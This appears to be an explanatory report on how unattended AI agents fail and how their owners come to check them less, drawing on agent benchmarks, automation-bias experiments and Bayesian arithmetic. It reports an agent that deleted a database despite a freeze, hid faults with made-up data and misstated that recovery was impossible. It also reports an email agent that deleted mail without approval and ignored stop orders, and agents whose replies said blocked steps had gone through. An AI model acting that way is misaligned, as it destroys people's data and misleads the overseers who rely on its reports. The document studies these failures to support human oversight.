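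In each trial, an agent investigated a simulated fault in a web application. On the second turn, it read a policy with eight rules about the form of its replies. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against each rule.

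Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models between March and April 2026 and tracked compliance with each rule in four of those models. The table shows the share of summaries that complied with two of the rules. Each figure is based on 30 trials or slightly fewer.

| Model | No bullet points: turn 5, 16, 25 | Incident number included: turn 5, 16, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73%, 33%, 20% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
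| Qwen 3.5 | 60%, 27%, 10% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77%, 60%, 63% | 37%, 97%, 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The pattern in the title is clear in Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5, uneven in Nemotron and absent in Gemma. It also does not hold for every rule. Mistral Large 3 almost always obeyed the bans on writing in the first person and on the word "however", but its compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. At every session length, Qwen 3.5 broke the requirement for a closing audit tag in more than half of its summaries. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title does, that some models gradually stop obeying some prohibitions while still meeting some requirements.

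Gamage's preferred explanation is that the policy competes with more and more text for the model's attention. Another possibility is that requirements reinforce themselves. Each reply that contains the incident number gives the model an example to copy, whereas avoiding a bullet point gives it nothing to copy. If the model does use a bullet point, that can become an example too. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

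All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage did not test whether compliance with a rule such as "never reveal a password" would decline at the same rate. A request for a long, structured summary also strongly encourages a model to use bullet points, and there may be no comparable pressure on an agent to pay an unapproved account.

At turn 25, a monitoring program that checked Mistral Large 3's summaries only for the incident number would have found perfect compliance, although 80% of them contained forbidden bullet points. Similarly, a firm might check that its agent lists a purchase order number for every payment but never check whether the agent has paid an unapproved account. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions during a session, at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5.

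### Two deletions that people noticed

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. Lemkin wrote on X that he found out while he was still working with the agent, which admitted the deletion when he questioned it. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Lemkin complained that the agent had earlier hidden faults in the app by making up data.

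In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She had told it to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without waiting. Yue noticed as it happened because she could follow the agent from her phone. It kept deleting emails after she messaged it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

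Yue said this happened because her inbox was too large for the agent's working memory. The software shortened the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait. In Gamage's experiment, by contrast, the rule remained in the conversation, but the model stopped following it. Repeating the rule might have helped in either case.

Lemkin and Yue both found out quickly because they were using the agent at the time, and because a missing database or a shrinking inbox is easy to see. A payment to the wrong supplier can be harder to notice because nothing is visibly missing. The two cases became public only because somebody noticed them, so they cannot show how long a wrong action by an unattended agent usually goes undetected.

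### Is inaction the commoner failure?

The claim that quiet failures lead users to miss rarer wrong actions assumes that agents fail to act more often than they act wrongly. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) counted both kinds of failure in simulated purchasing projects in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* Over 44 messages, a user asked the agent to carry out steps such as choosing a vendor and placing the order. The user asked for some steps too early, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps without asking the agent to repeat them. The agent was supposed to carry out each step once, when the user asked for it and everything it depended on was complete.

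The table shows the errors in 128 projects when the agent had only the conversation to work from. The wrong actions are steps that the agent repeated, started too early or carried out after the user cancelled them. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before each reply.

| Model and project | Wrong actions | Steps left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 138 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 116 | 24 |
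| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 22 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 48 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 176 | 79 |

Wrong actions outnumbered steps left undone in every row. Some were not real wrong actions, because the scoring counted a step as carried out if the agent quoted the step's codes while declining to do it. More lenient scoring reduced the wrong actions in the first row from 138 to 95, still well above the 35 steps left undone.

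These totals depend heavily on the test's design, because every project contained a fixed number of traps, so the error rates are more informative. In an earlier version of the 10-step test, Qwen3-235B left undone about 2% of the steps it should have carried out and wrongly repeated a finished step in 43% of the cases where the user mentioned one. At those rates, the two errors would be equally common if users mentioned finished work about once for every 21 steps they requested. If they mentioned it less often, undone steps would outnumber repeated ones. Inaction could therefore be more common in ordinary work, even though wrong action was more common in the test.

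A single sentence in the instructions could also reduce repetition. Without reasoning, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated finished steps 22 times in 32 projects. When the instructions said to perform each step once, repeats fell to five, but the agent still left 36 steps undone. When Zhang and colleagues replaced most of the conversation in the agent's memory with a search for similar past messages, the number of steps that Qwen3-235B left undone in 10-step projects rose from 35 to 157.

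Zhang and colleagues also ran the same model on *PM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents remember to do things later. Over a simulated week, the agent has to carry out 81 tasks at the right time or in response to the right event. Working from the conversation alone, Qwen3-235B failed to do about 34 of them. About eight times it acted when nothing was due or when a different task was due, and about four times it acted on cancelled or outdated plans. Inaction was roughly three to four times as common as wrong action, close to the reverse of the result in the purchasing projects.

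The difference makes sense given what each test demanded. In the purchasing projects, the user's messages prompted the agent to act, sometimes when it should not have. In the simulated week, the agent had to check the clock or look for news without a reminder, and it often failed to. The first test resembles the work of a scheduled agent that pays whatever invoices it receives, and the second is more like the work of one that must remember to chase a missing invoice next Thursday. *PM-Bench* also found that methods that led agents to complete more of the due tasks often increased how frequently they acted at the wrong time, while cautious methods left more tasks undone.

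The ratio of omissions to wrong actions also depends on how a study defines them. Naagarajan and Streif classed most of their failed runs as omissions because they could not find a step that had made the goal unreachable. In a simulated airline test, Zhang and colleagues looked for any change to the records that was not in the correct solution, and found at least one in 54 of 100 conversations with Qwen3-235B. An agent that makes an unnecessary change and then fails to do what the customer wanted could count as an omission under the first definition and a wrong action under the second.

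The ratio for unattended agents in ordinary use is unknown. It varies with the model, the instructions, the agent's memory and the kind of work. The tests above cannot establish it, because their design determined how many opportunities there were for each error. Wu's production incidents cannot establish it either, because they include only failures that somebody found.

Safeguards against wrong action may make inaction a larger share of the remaining errors. Zhang and colleagues added software that blocked any step that was finished, cancelled or not yet ready. In the 10-step projects, the share that Qwen3-235B completed without error rose from 38% to 98%. When the model also used reasoning, seven of the eight remaining errors were steps left undone, because the software could not make the agent take the right step. In 70 of 86 blocked attempts by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's reply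 still read as if the work had gone through. These false reports disappeared when the software reported the block to the agent before the agent replied to the user.

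## What users learn from failures they notice and failures they miss

An agent's owner can learn only from the skipped and misdirected payments they find out about. Researchers have directly studied the effect of known failures, using automatic warning systems. The argument that hidden failures make people check less is weaker, because it relies on arithmetic and on experiments about learning from incomplete feedback.

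### Reliance and compliance

A warning system, such as an alarm for engine faults, has four possible outcomes:

| | There is a problem | There is no problem |
|---|---|---|
| The system warns | Hit | False alarm |
| The system stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

Joachim Meyer argued in 2001 and 2004 that people depend on alarm systems in two ways, an account Wickens and Colcombe summarize in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Compliance is the user's readiness to act when a warning comes, and reliance is the user's readiness to carry on with other work when none does. If the invoice agent writes that it cannot match an invoice to an order, the owner complies by looking into it. If the agent sends no such message, the owner relies on its silence by assuming that every payment went through.

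Each response has a probability that ought to govern it:

```
chance that a warning is right = hits / (hits + false alarms)
chance that silence is right   = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)
```

Statisticians call these the positive and negative predictive values. By Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on the first and reliance only on the second. Misses happen only when the system is silent, so its record of misses has no bearing on whether a warning is true. False alarms are equally irrelevant when the system is silent.

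Suppose the invoice agent receives 200 invoices, skips eight and never sends a warning. An owner who takes silence to mean success will be right about 192 of the 200, or 96%. The owner can be right this often simply because failures are rare, even if the agent reports none of them.

### Thirty-two students and a gauge

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are independent. They asked 32 students to do two tasks at once and treat both as equally important. In one task, students used a joystick to control a target that kept drifting away. In the other, they watched a gauge and pressed a key if its value left a safe range. Reading the gauge took effort because a bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and the safe range changed every 30 seconds.

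After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group had no help, while the other three had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure.

| Aid | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Warning is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
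| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 100% | 56% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 56% | 100% |

The two faulty aids were each right in 48 of 80 trials, so any difference between those groups came from the kind of error. The next table shows how often students gave the same answer as the aid and how quickly they reacted to its correct warnings.

| | Perfect | Prone to misses | Prone to false alarms |
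|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct warning | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| Agreed with a correct silence | 93% | 82% | 92% |
| Agreed with a miss | – | 5% | – |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | – | 35% |
| Reaction to a correct warning | 0.41 seconds | 0.37 seconds | 1.69 seconds |

Students whose aid missed 32 of the 40 failures found about 95% of those 32 by watching the gauge themselves. But this vigilance also led them to report failures that had not happened in 18% of the trials where the aid was rightly silent, and it made their joystick control worse than that of students with the perfect aid. They still trusted the aid's few warnings completely and reacted to them as fast as the perfect-aid group did. The misses had lowered their reliance on the aid's silence but had not changed their compliance with its warnings, as Meyer recommends.

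False alarms slowed students' reactions to true warnings, to well above the 0.91 seconds that the unaided group needed on comparable trials. They also worsened joystick control in trials where nothing was wrong and the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid warned them, but they kept checking it. They were worse than students with no aid at telling failures from normal readings, whereas the miss-prone group did about as well as the unaided one.

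Dixon and colleagues told the students in advance which kind of error their aid would make. The screen also flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had answered correctly, so anyone who had gone along with a miss found out within seconds. The study therefore shows only the effect of misses that people notice, whereas silent inaction by an agent mostly stays hidden. The students were more like an owner who knows that the agent skips invoices and gets a list from the bank every evening showing which ones.

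Each group also had only about eight students, and the researchers dropped one student from the miss-prone group for unusually poor joystick control. But other experiments support the result for misses.

### Where people look

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked eye movements to measure checking directly. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and monitored gauges for ten system failures. A miss-prone aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm, while an aid prone to false alarms missed one failure and gave three false alarms.

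During quiet periods, pilots with a perfect aid spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13.0% for pilots with no aid and 18.6% for pilots with a miss-prone aid. The extra checking did not help pilots with the miss-prone aid find more failures. When they were busy inspecting a target, they detected 58% of the failures, compared with 92% for unaided pilots.

The researchers had also told these pilots which way the aid would err. If a failure went undetected for 30 seconds, the screen flashed bright red and an alarm sounded.

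People can even overreact to errors they see. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, decision makers often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect and each error shocks them. This underestimation is the opposite of what the claim about agents predicts. The reaction may also depend on how recent the error is. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, people drove a simulated agricultural vehicle with an unreliable collision-avoidance system, and the more recent its errors, the less reliable they judged it to be. An owner who found a skipped invoice yesterday might therefore be warier than one who found a skipped invoice last spring.

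These judgments affect what people do. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies showing that operators are more likely to accept advice from automation they think is reliable.

### Do false alarms make people check more?

An agent that asks its owner a needless question raises a false alarm. If false alarms lower reliance, as they did for the students with the gauge, needless questions might help by making the owner look more closely at the work the agent did not ask about. Experiments disagree on whether this happens.

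Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms do broader damage because people notice them, whereas misses may go unnoticed. People may then conclude that the aid is bad without working out which of its outputs to distrust. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people who monitored a drone using a collision-avoidance aid, with both kinds of error made equally noticeable. Trust fell by similar amounts with either kind. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the aid prone to false alarms, as Meyer's account predicts. This supports the idea that the earlier imbalance arose because false alarms were more noticeable, but it does not settle the matter, because comparing two faulty aids cannot show whether false alarms also reduced reliance a little.

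Meyer's own group got a conflicting result. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue suggested that the digit was there or a green cue suggested that it was not. The researchers compared these answers with the students' answers in blocks without cues. Both cues were equally visible, and the students learned after every image whether they had been right.

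For half of the students, the green cue's accuracy was fixed at 90%, and only the red cue's accuracy varied. These students relied on the green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time, but gave it no measurable weight when the red cue was right only 75% of the time. For the other half, making the green cue less accurate did not change how students responded to the red one. So false alarms reduced reliance even when they were no more visible than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to warnings, or that they fear overlooking something more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them cautious.

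Wickens and Colcombe found another pattern in student pilots, who steered with a joystick while an aid warned them of approaching aircraft. In one experiment, the aid missed 10 of 46 real conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In another, an aid designed to warn more readily missed only four but gave 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second aid but steered better, as would be expected if they felt free to stop watching for aircraft while it was silent. Because misses fell as false alarms rose, the benefit of fewer misses could have hidden any harm from the false alarms.

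It would be unwise, then, to count on needless questions to keep an owner alert, because they may instead teach the owner to ignore questions. Alarm standards in process plants address the same problem. The experiments agree about misses. Where they compared reliance on miss-prone and other aids, people relied less on the aid they knew was prone to misses. A few misses may be enough to reduce reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses cut reliance sharply, while it took a larger rise in false alarms to lower compliance.

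### When some results never arrive

Managers learn how the people they hire perform, but never how the rejected applicants would have done. Psychologists call this selective feedback. The owner of an agent that pays invoices is in a similar position, because they find out whether the agent paid an invoice only if they check it or the supplier complains.

*Living and Learning*, which includes two experiments with a recruitment task, proposes that people base their beliefs on the cases they have experienced and cannot correct for how those cases were selected, even when their own decisions selected them. If that is right, an owner who has seen one skipped invoice will believe that only about one was skipped.

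However, *Constructivist Coding*, by Elwin and colleagues, found that people who had learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse than others. It argues that this is because people fill in the outcomes they don't see, using what they know about the task. For example, a manager who turns someone down as unsuitable may later remember that person as an unsuitable applicant, although nobody ever found out whether they were. The thesis *Human Rationality* adds that because people store such guesses alongside real observations, they can underestimate the frequency of the cases they were looking for.

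An owner's estimate of how often an agent fails then depends on what they assume about the work they didn't check. An owner who thinks of the agent as software that pays invoices will probably count each unchecked invoice as paid. One who assumes that a few invoices always go unpaid will count some of the unchecked ones as failures and may come close to the true failure rate. If people do tend to expect automation to be perfect, the first assumption is more likely, but none of these experiments tested this with agents.

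Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, studied a choice closer to the owner's decision to check. Their participants judged a series of cases from several clues. Some learned the right answer every time, and others learned it only after a positive decision, just as an inspector finds out what is in a suitcase only by opening it. After 300 learning trials, people with full feedback did best, by a small margin. People with restricted feedback generally made fewer positive decisions, which for an agent's owner would mean fewer checks.

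The exception was when only 20% of the cases were positive. People with restricted feedback then ended up making about as many positive decisions as the others, although they took longer to get there. Skipped invoices are even rarer, at 4% in the example above, so the experiment's evidence for a drop in checking is weakest in the condition most like an agent's work. Stewart and colleagues found in simulations that overconfidence about cases without feedback could explain their results. An earlier computer model by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, also suggested that this kind of feedback can hinder learning.

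A person can also hold on to a false belief by avoiding whatever would disprove it. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw colored balls from two bags with identical contents. The researchers rigged the first 16 draws so that 12 came from one bag and four from the other, which tends to make one bag seem better, and then let people choose for themselves. The false belief lasted when the good result was avoiding a loss, but not when it was winning points. Vanlooy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which both gains and losses were possible. When 75% of draws gave a good result, people settled early on the bag they preferred and stayed wrong about the other, but when 25% did, they tried both bags and corrected their mistake.

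An agent that usually succeeds resembles the generous bags, in that its owner has little reason to look for trouble. But the owner is in a worse position than the people who drew from the bags. Those people always saw which ball came out, so they could stay wrong only about the bag they avoided. The owner doesn't see all of the agent's results, and can stay wrong about the agent even while using it every day.

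An agent can also give its owner false feedback, for example by reporting a skipped invoice as paid. In the hiring and inspection tasks, people who received no feedback were at least not misled in this way. Making cautious guesses about missing outcomes doesn't protect the owner if no outcome appears to be missing.

### What one noticed failure in eight does to an estimate

Arithmetic shows how far a reasonable person could go wrong. Return to the agent that handled 200 invoices and silently skipped eight, a true failure rate of 4%. Suppose that its owner starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the owner notices *k* failures in *n* jobs, Bayes' theorem gives each possible failure rate *p* a new weight:

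```
weight of p  ∝  p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)
average of p =  (k + 1) / (n + 2)
```

The average is the owner's estimate. The last column of the table gives the range that would have a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the owner had noticed every failure.

| Failures noticed, out of 8 | Estimated failure rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9/202 = 4.5% | 2.1% to 7.7% |
| 1 | 2/202 = 1.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
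| 0 | 1/202 = 0.5% | 0.0% to 1.8% |

An owner who notices only one of the eight failures will estimate a failure rate less than a quarter as high as an owner who notices all eight. They will also be too confident in this estimate, because the true rate of 4% lies outside their estimated range. Their calculation is correct, but they have counted seven skipped invoices as paid.

More experience of the same kind would not show users how often their agent fails. If an agent fails on a fraction *p* of jobs and its owner notices a fraction *q* of those failures, the chance that any one job produces a noticed failure is *p* × *q*. This chance is 0.5% both for an agent that fails 4% of the time with one in eight failures noticed and for an agent that fails 0.5% of the time with every failure noticed. Both owners would expect to notice one failure per 200 jobs, and their records would look alike however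 long they kept them.

An owner who knows the notice rate can correct for it by dividing:

```
true failure rate ≈ noticed failures / (jobs × notice rate)
                  = 1 / (200 × 1/8)
                  = 4%
```

A comparison with a few months of bank statements would supply the notice rate.

The correction removes the bias but doesn't supply the missing information. If the owner repeats the full Bayesian calculation with a notice rate of one in eight, the average rises to 7.9% and the 95% range runs from about 1% to 22%. The average is too high because a uniform prior gives high failure rates as much weight as low ones, and a single discovery is too little evidence to rule them out. The owner would reasonably conclude that they don't know how reliable the agent is, which is a reason to check it.

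The notice rate also depends on how many invoices the owner checks. Suppose a check always finds a skipped invoice, and supplier complaints reveal one in ten of those left unchecked. An owner who checks a random half of the invoices will notice 55% of the failures, or about 4.4 of the eight. If the owner then checks only one invoice in ten, the notice rate drops to 19%, or about 1.5 of the eight. Discoveries fall by about two-thirds although the agent has not improved. An owner who mistakes this for an improvement may check even fewer invoices. The owner can avoid this mistake by dividing the failures found in checks by the number of invoices checked.

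Suppose the agent skips invoice 201 for the owner who has noticed one failure so far. If the owner finds out, the estimate rises from 0.99% to 1.48%, and it would take another 100 invoices with no noticed failure to bring it back to 0.99%. If the owner does not find out, the estimate falls to 0.985%. Noticed inaction should therefore lead to more checking, and unnoticed inaction to slightly less each time, because a lower estimate justifies a longer interval between checks.

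The calculation also shows that quiet failures teach users to relax no more than successes do, contrary to how the claim is usually put. The estimate would have moved by the same tiny amount if the agent had paid invoice 201. Users relax because of a long run of apparent successes, and silent inaction matters because it makes some of those successes false. An owner who stops checking makes a good decision if the agent really does pay everything and a worse one if it is the agent in the example, but has the same evidence in both cases.

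Several experiments show that people look harder when they know an aid misses things. The conclusion that they look less when misses stay hidden is an inference, because none of these studies held a system's failure rate constant and varied only how many failures its users could see.

### An agent is not an alarm

Comparing agents with warning systems is useful, but the shared terms can mislead. Johnson's *Type of automation failure* matches an aid's misses with omission errors by its operator, and its false alarms with commission errors. An agent's skipped invoice can be treated as a miss, but a wrong payment is not a false alarm. A false alarm is a message, so the person who receives it can look and see that nothing is wrong, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier sends no message. The findings about false alarms apply to an agent's needless questions, but they give no reason to think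 that wrong payments would put an owner on guard before the owner noticed one.

A warning aid also does not change what it monitors, and the students who distrusted theirs could read the gauge on the same screen. The invoice agent both does the work and reports on it, so an owner who distrusts the report has to log in to the bank and compare records. Because each check takes longer, the owner may do less extra checking after a known failure than the students did.

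Meyer's account concerns a system that either warns or stays silent, but an agent usually sends a summary instead. The formula for silence still works if a report of "done" takes its place. For example, if an agent reports 200 payments and has made 192, its reports are right 96% of the time. The experiments with gauges and cues cannot show whether people treat a confident statement the same way as the absence of an alarm. The green cue in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues is the closest thing to a report of "done", and the students gave it less weight than they should have.

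Failures were also far more common in the laboratory. The miss-prone aid's silence was wrong 44% of the time in a session with 40 minutes of scored trials, while the agent's silence is wrong 4% of the time over weeks. A student who trusted silence would have seen the screen flash red repeatedly, whereas an owner who noticed every skipped invoice would still see long stretches without a failure.

The claim about agents also assumes that an owner who thinks the agent completes its work will stop checking for payments to the wrong supplier. People do not always generalize from one kind of failure to another. The students with the miss-prone aid rightly distrusted its silence and kept trusting its warnings. Similarly, an owner who discovers several skipped invoices might start counting the payments every evening but never check the suppliers' names.

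## Why people check automation less: flight simulators and inspection intervals

An owner who believes that an agent rarely fails has good reason to check it less often. But experiments in flight simulators show that people also neglect to check automation they consider unreliable. Correcting an owner's estimate of the failure rate might therefore not be enough to make them check as often as before.

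### Eighty students and a monitoring aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. Their most demanding task was to follow a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch a map and four gauges, and press a button when they passed a marked point or when a gauge entered its red zone. Every student faced 100 of these events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

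Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. It stayed silent at six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive at six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. A student could therefore catch any of the aid's errors by looking at another part of the screen.

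| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 where the aid stayed silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed 3% of the same six events, compared with 41% for students with the aid, so the aid caused nearly all of these omission errors. It also led to many commission errors. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong directives, and 23.1% followed all six.

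Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 events, which makes their accuracy 59%. The average is probably correct, because it fits the other totals. The 3.56 silent events they noticed, the 2.08 wrong directives they resisted and the 83.03 in the third row add up to exactly 88.67.

In the NASA figures, students with an aid gave about five more correct responses over all 100 events than students without one. They gained about 11 on the events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 where it erred. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that people without an aid outperformed people with one, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The NASA figures show such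 a gap for the events where the aid erred. The students would have been better off without the aid overall if each extra error did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each error the aid prevented. Similarly, an invoice agent could make fewer mistakes than its owner and still lose the firm money, if the mistakes that remain are payments to the wrong company.

The aid alerted the students to 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. Although they underrated the aid, they missed events that unaided students caught, so overtrust, the second link of the claim about agents, cannot alone explain their errors.

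Differences in trust between students may still have mattered. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors (correlations between −0.28 and −0.44), although one sentence in the paper's text contradicts this. Distrust may have made these students look at the gauges more. But students who looked at the gauges more would also have seen more of the aid's failures, which could produce the same correlation.

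Two other beliefs correlated more strongly with errors: that the aid made the student more accurate, and that it let the student hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Both correlated with omission errors at 0.44. For commission errors, the correlation was 0.59 for the first belief and 0.66 for the second. These figures are rough because the analysis included only 39 students, but they suggest that a person can know that a machine makes mistakes and still regard watching the gauges as the machine's job.

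### A partner, a prompt and a warning

Skitka then tested several possible remedies on 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch for events. The helper also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive from the aid.

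The training also varied. One group learned that they could verify the aid's directives, and another learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people using such aids tend to make omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them.

Only the third kind of training significantly reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 in the group that could verify and 3.31 in the group that had to verify. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six and did not change significantly with a partner, a prompt or any of the training.

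A possible reason is that a wrong directive can remind a trained person of the lesson, but nothing prompts them when the aid is silent. If so, a warning about agents' mistakes might help an owner question a suspicious message but would help less with noticing an invoice that no message mentions. More broadly, Alberdi and colleagues argue that the term "over-reliance" obscures several different causes of omission errors, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of them.

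### Professional pilots

Students in a laboratory have less at stake and far less practice than airline crews. Mosier, Skitka and Heers therefore gave professional pilots simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, which display most flight information on computer screens.

The researchers made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked through the results afterward, and it does not show that feeling accountable makes pilots check more, since careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Telling staff that they are responsible for an agent's work may therefore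 not change how closely they check it.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they sometimes remembered seeing cues that had not been there but that they would have expected. This is a problem for any study that asks people how they check, because an owner could sincerely remember comparing a payment with its invoice without having done it.

Adding a second professional may not solve the problem either. Skitka mentions a companion simulation at NASA in which two-pilot crews still made these errors. No pilots flew alone, however, so the simulation could not show whether they would have made more.

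### Failing to look

The students who followed wrong directives may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked but believed the computer. Skitka's last three studies tried to distinguish these explanations by giving people the contrary evidence in writing.

In one study, 70 students imagined flying an airliner after hearing a bang and smelling smoke. A computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each with different figures for how often the computer and the gauges were right. Two similar studies used a car with a possible oil problem and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating.

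Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The averages were 0.01 for the airliner, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, so the students as a whole had no preference for the computer. In the airliner story, most of them followed whichever source was more reliable.

Participants leaned toward action when only one source called for it. The average in the reactor study was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. This is mildly encouraging for owners of agents, because if an agent reports that all is well and the bank statement shows a missing payment, the statement is the source that calls for action.

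Skitka concludes that the simulator students failed to look for contrary evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it. The support is indirect, because reading about an emergency is very different from flying through one, and the written stories supplied reliability figures that real users seldom have. But the conclusion is consistent with eye-tracking evidence from the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, in which pilots with a perfect aid looked at the gauges for less than half as long as pilots with no aid.

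An owner who opens the bank statement and sees nine payments for ten invoices will therefore probably believe the statement. But the owner has to open it first, and people using Skitka's simulator overlooked even evidence a few inches away on the same screen.

### Steady reliability and competing work

People can monitor automation well when they have nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in 1993, in the first experiments to measure how automation-induced complacency affects performance. Participants in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied during the session for others.

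After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability had become much worse than the others at detecting its failures. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task, and people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of system. In Skitka's second experiment, the partner also had arithmetic to do, which may explain why having a partner helped so little.

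In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency about automation appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found that it affects both experts and novices, and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

The firm's owner is in much the same position as the people who did worst in these experiments. The agent's reliability is constant, since it skips about 4% of invoices every month, and the owner handed over the invoices to do other work. But the comparison is loose, because a person in a simulator shifts their gaze between displays every few seconds, while the owner decides every few days whether to log in to the bank. That decision depends less on lapses of attention and more on the effort of checking.

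### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. A person with several tasks sometimes has to look away from each of them, and a failure may happen then. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often the person should have looked, then show that the person looked less often.

Constant attention is an unrealistic standard. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible for people. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* instead assigns a penalty to each way a simulator pilot can divide attention and looks for the one with the lowest penalty. In this model, the best way to divide attention was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was.

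Applying the model to results from an earlier experiment showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, but became more efficient with time. If growing complacency had caused their poor performance, their monitoring should have become less efficient, so this finding casts doubt on the usual interpretation of such results.

Aerossurance's *Complacency* describes the work of the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, who would replace the word "complacency" with two questions about how large people think a risk is and how much risk they will accept. A near miss at Bessacarr in England in 2015 illustrates the first question. A team of railway workers walked back from a job along a line that was still open to trains. They did it again after lunch because nothing had gone wrong the first time, although the safe walk in the morning was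 little evidence that the afternoon walk would be safe.

The invoice agent's owner can use a simple calculation to weigh the cost of checking against the cost of skipped invoices. Suppose each check costs *c* dollars of the owner's time, the agent skips an average of *λ* invoices a day, and each skipped invoice costs *h* dollars a day until the owner finds it. The owner checks every *T* days, and each check reveals every invoice skipped since the last one.

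1. Between two checks, the agent skips *λT* invoices on average.
2. It is equally likely to skip an invoice at any time in that period, so a skipped invoice waits an average of *T*/2 days for discovery and costs *hT*/2.
3. One check and the failures that precede it therefore cost *c* + *λhT*²/2 in total.
4. Dividing by *T* gives the cost per day.

```
cost per day  =  c/T + λhT/2
best interval =  √(2c / (λh))
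```

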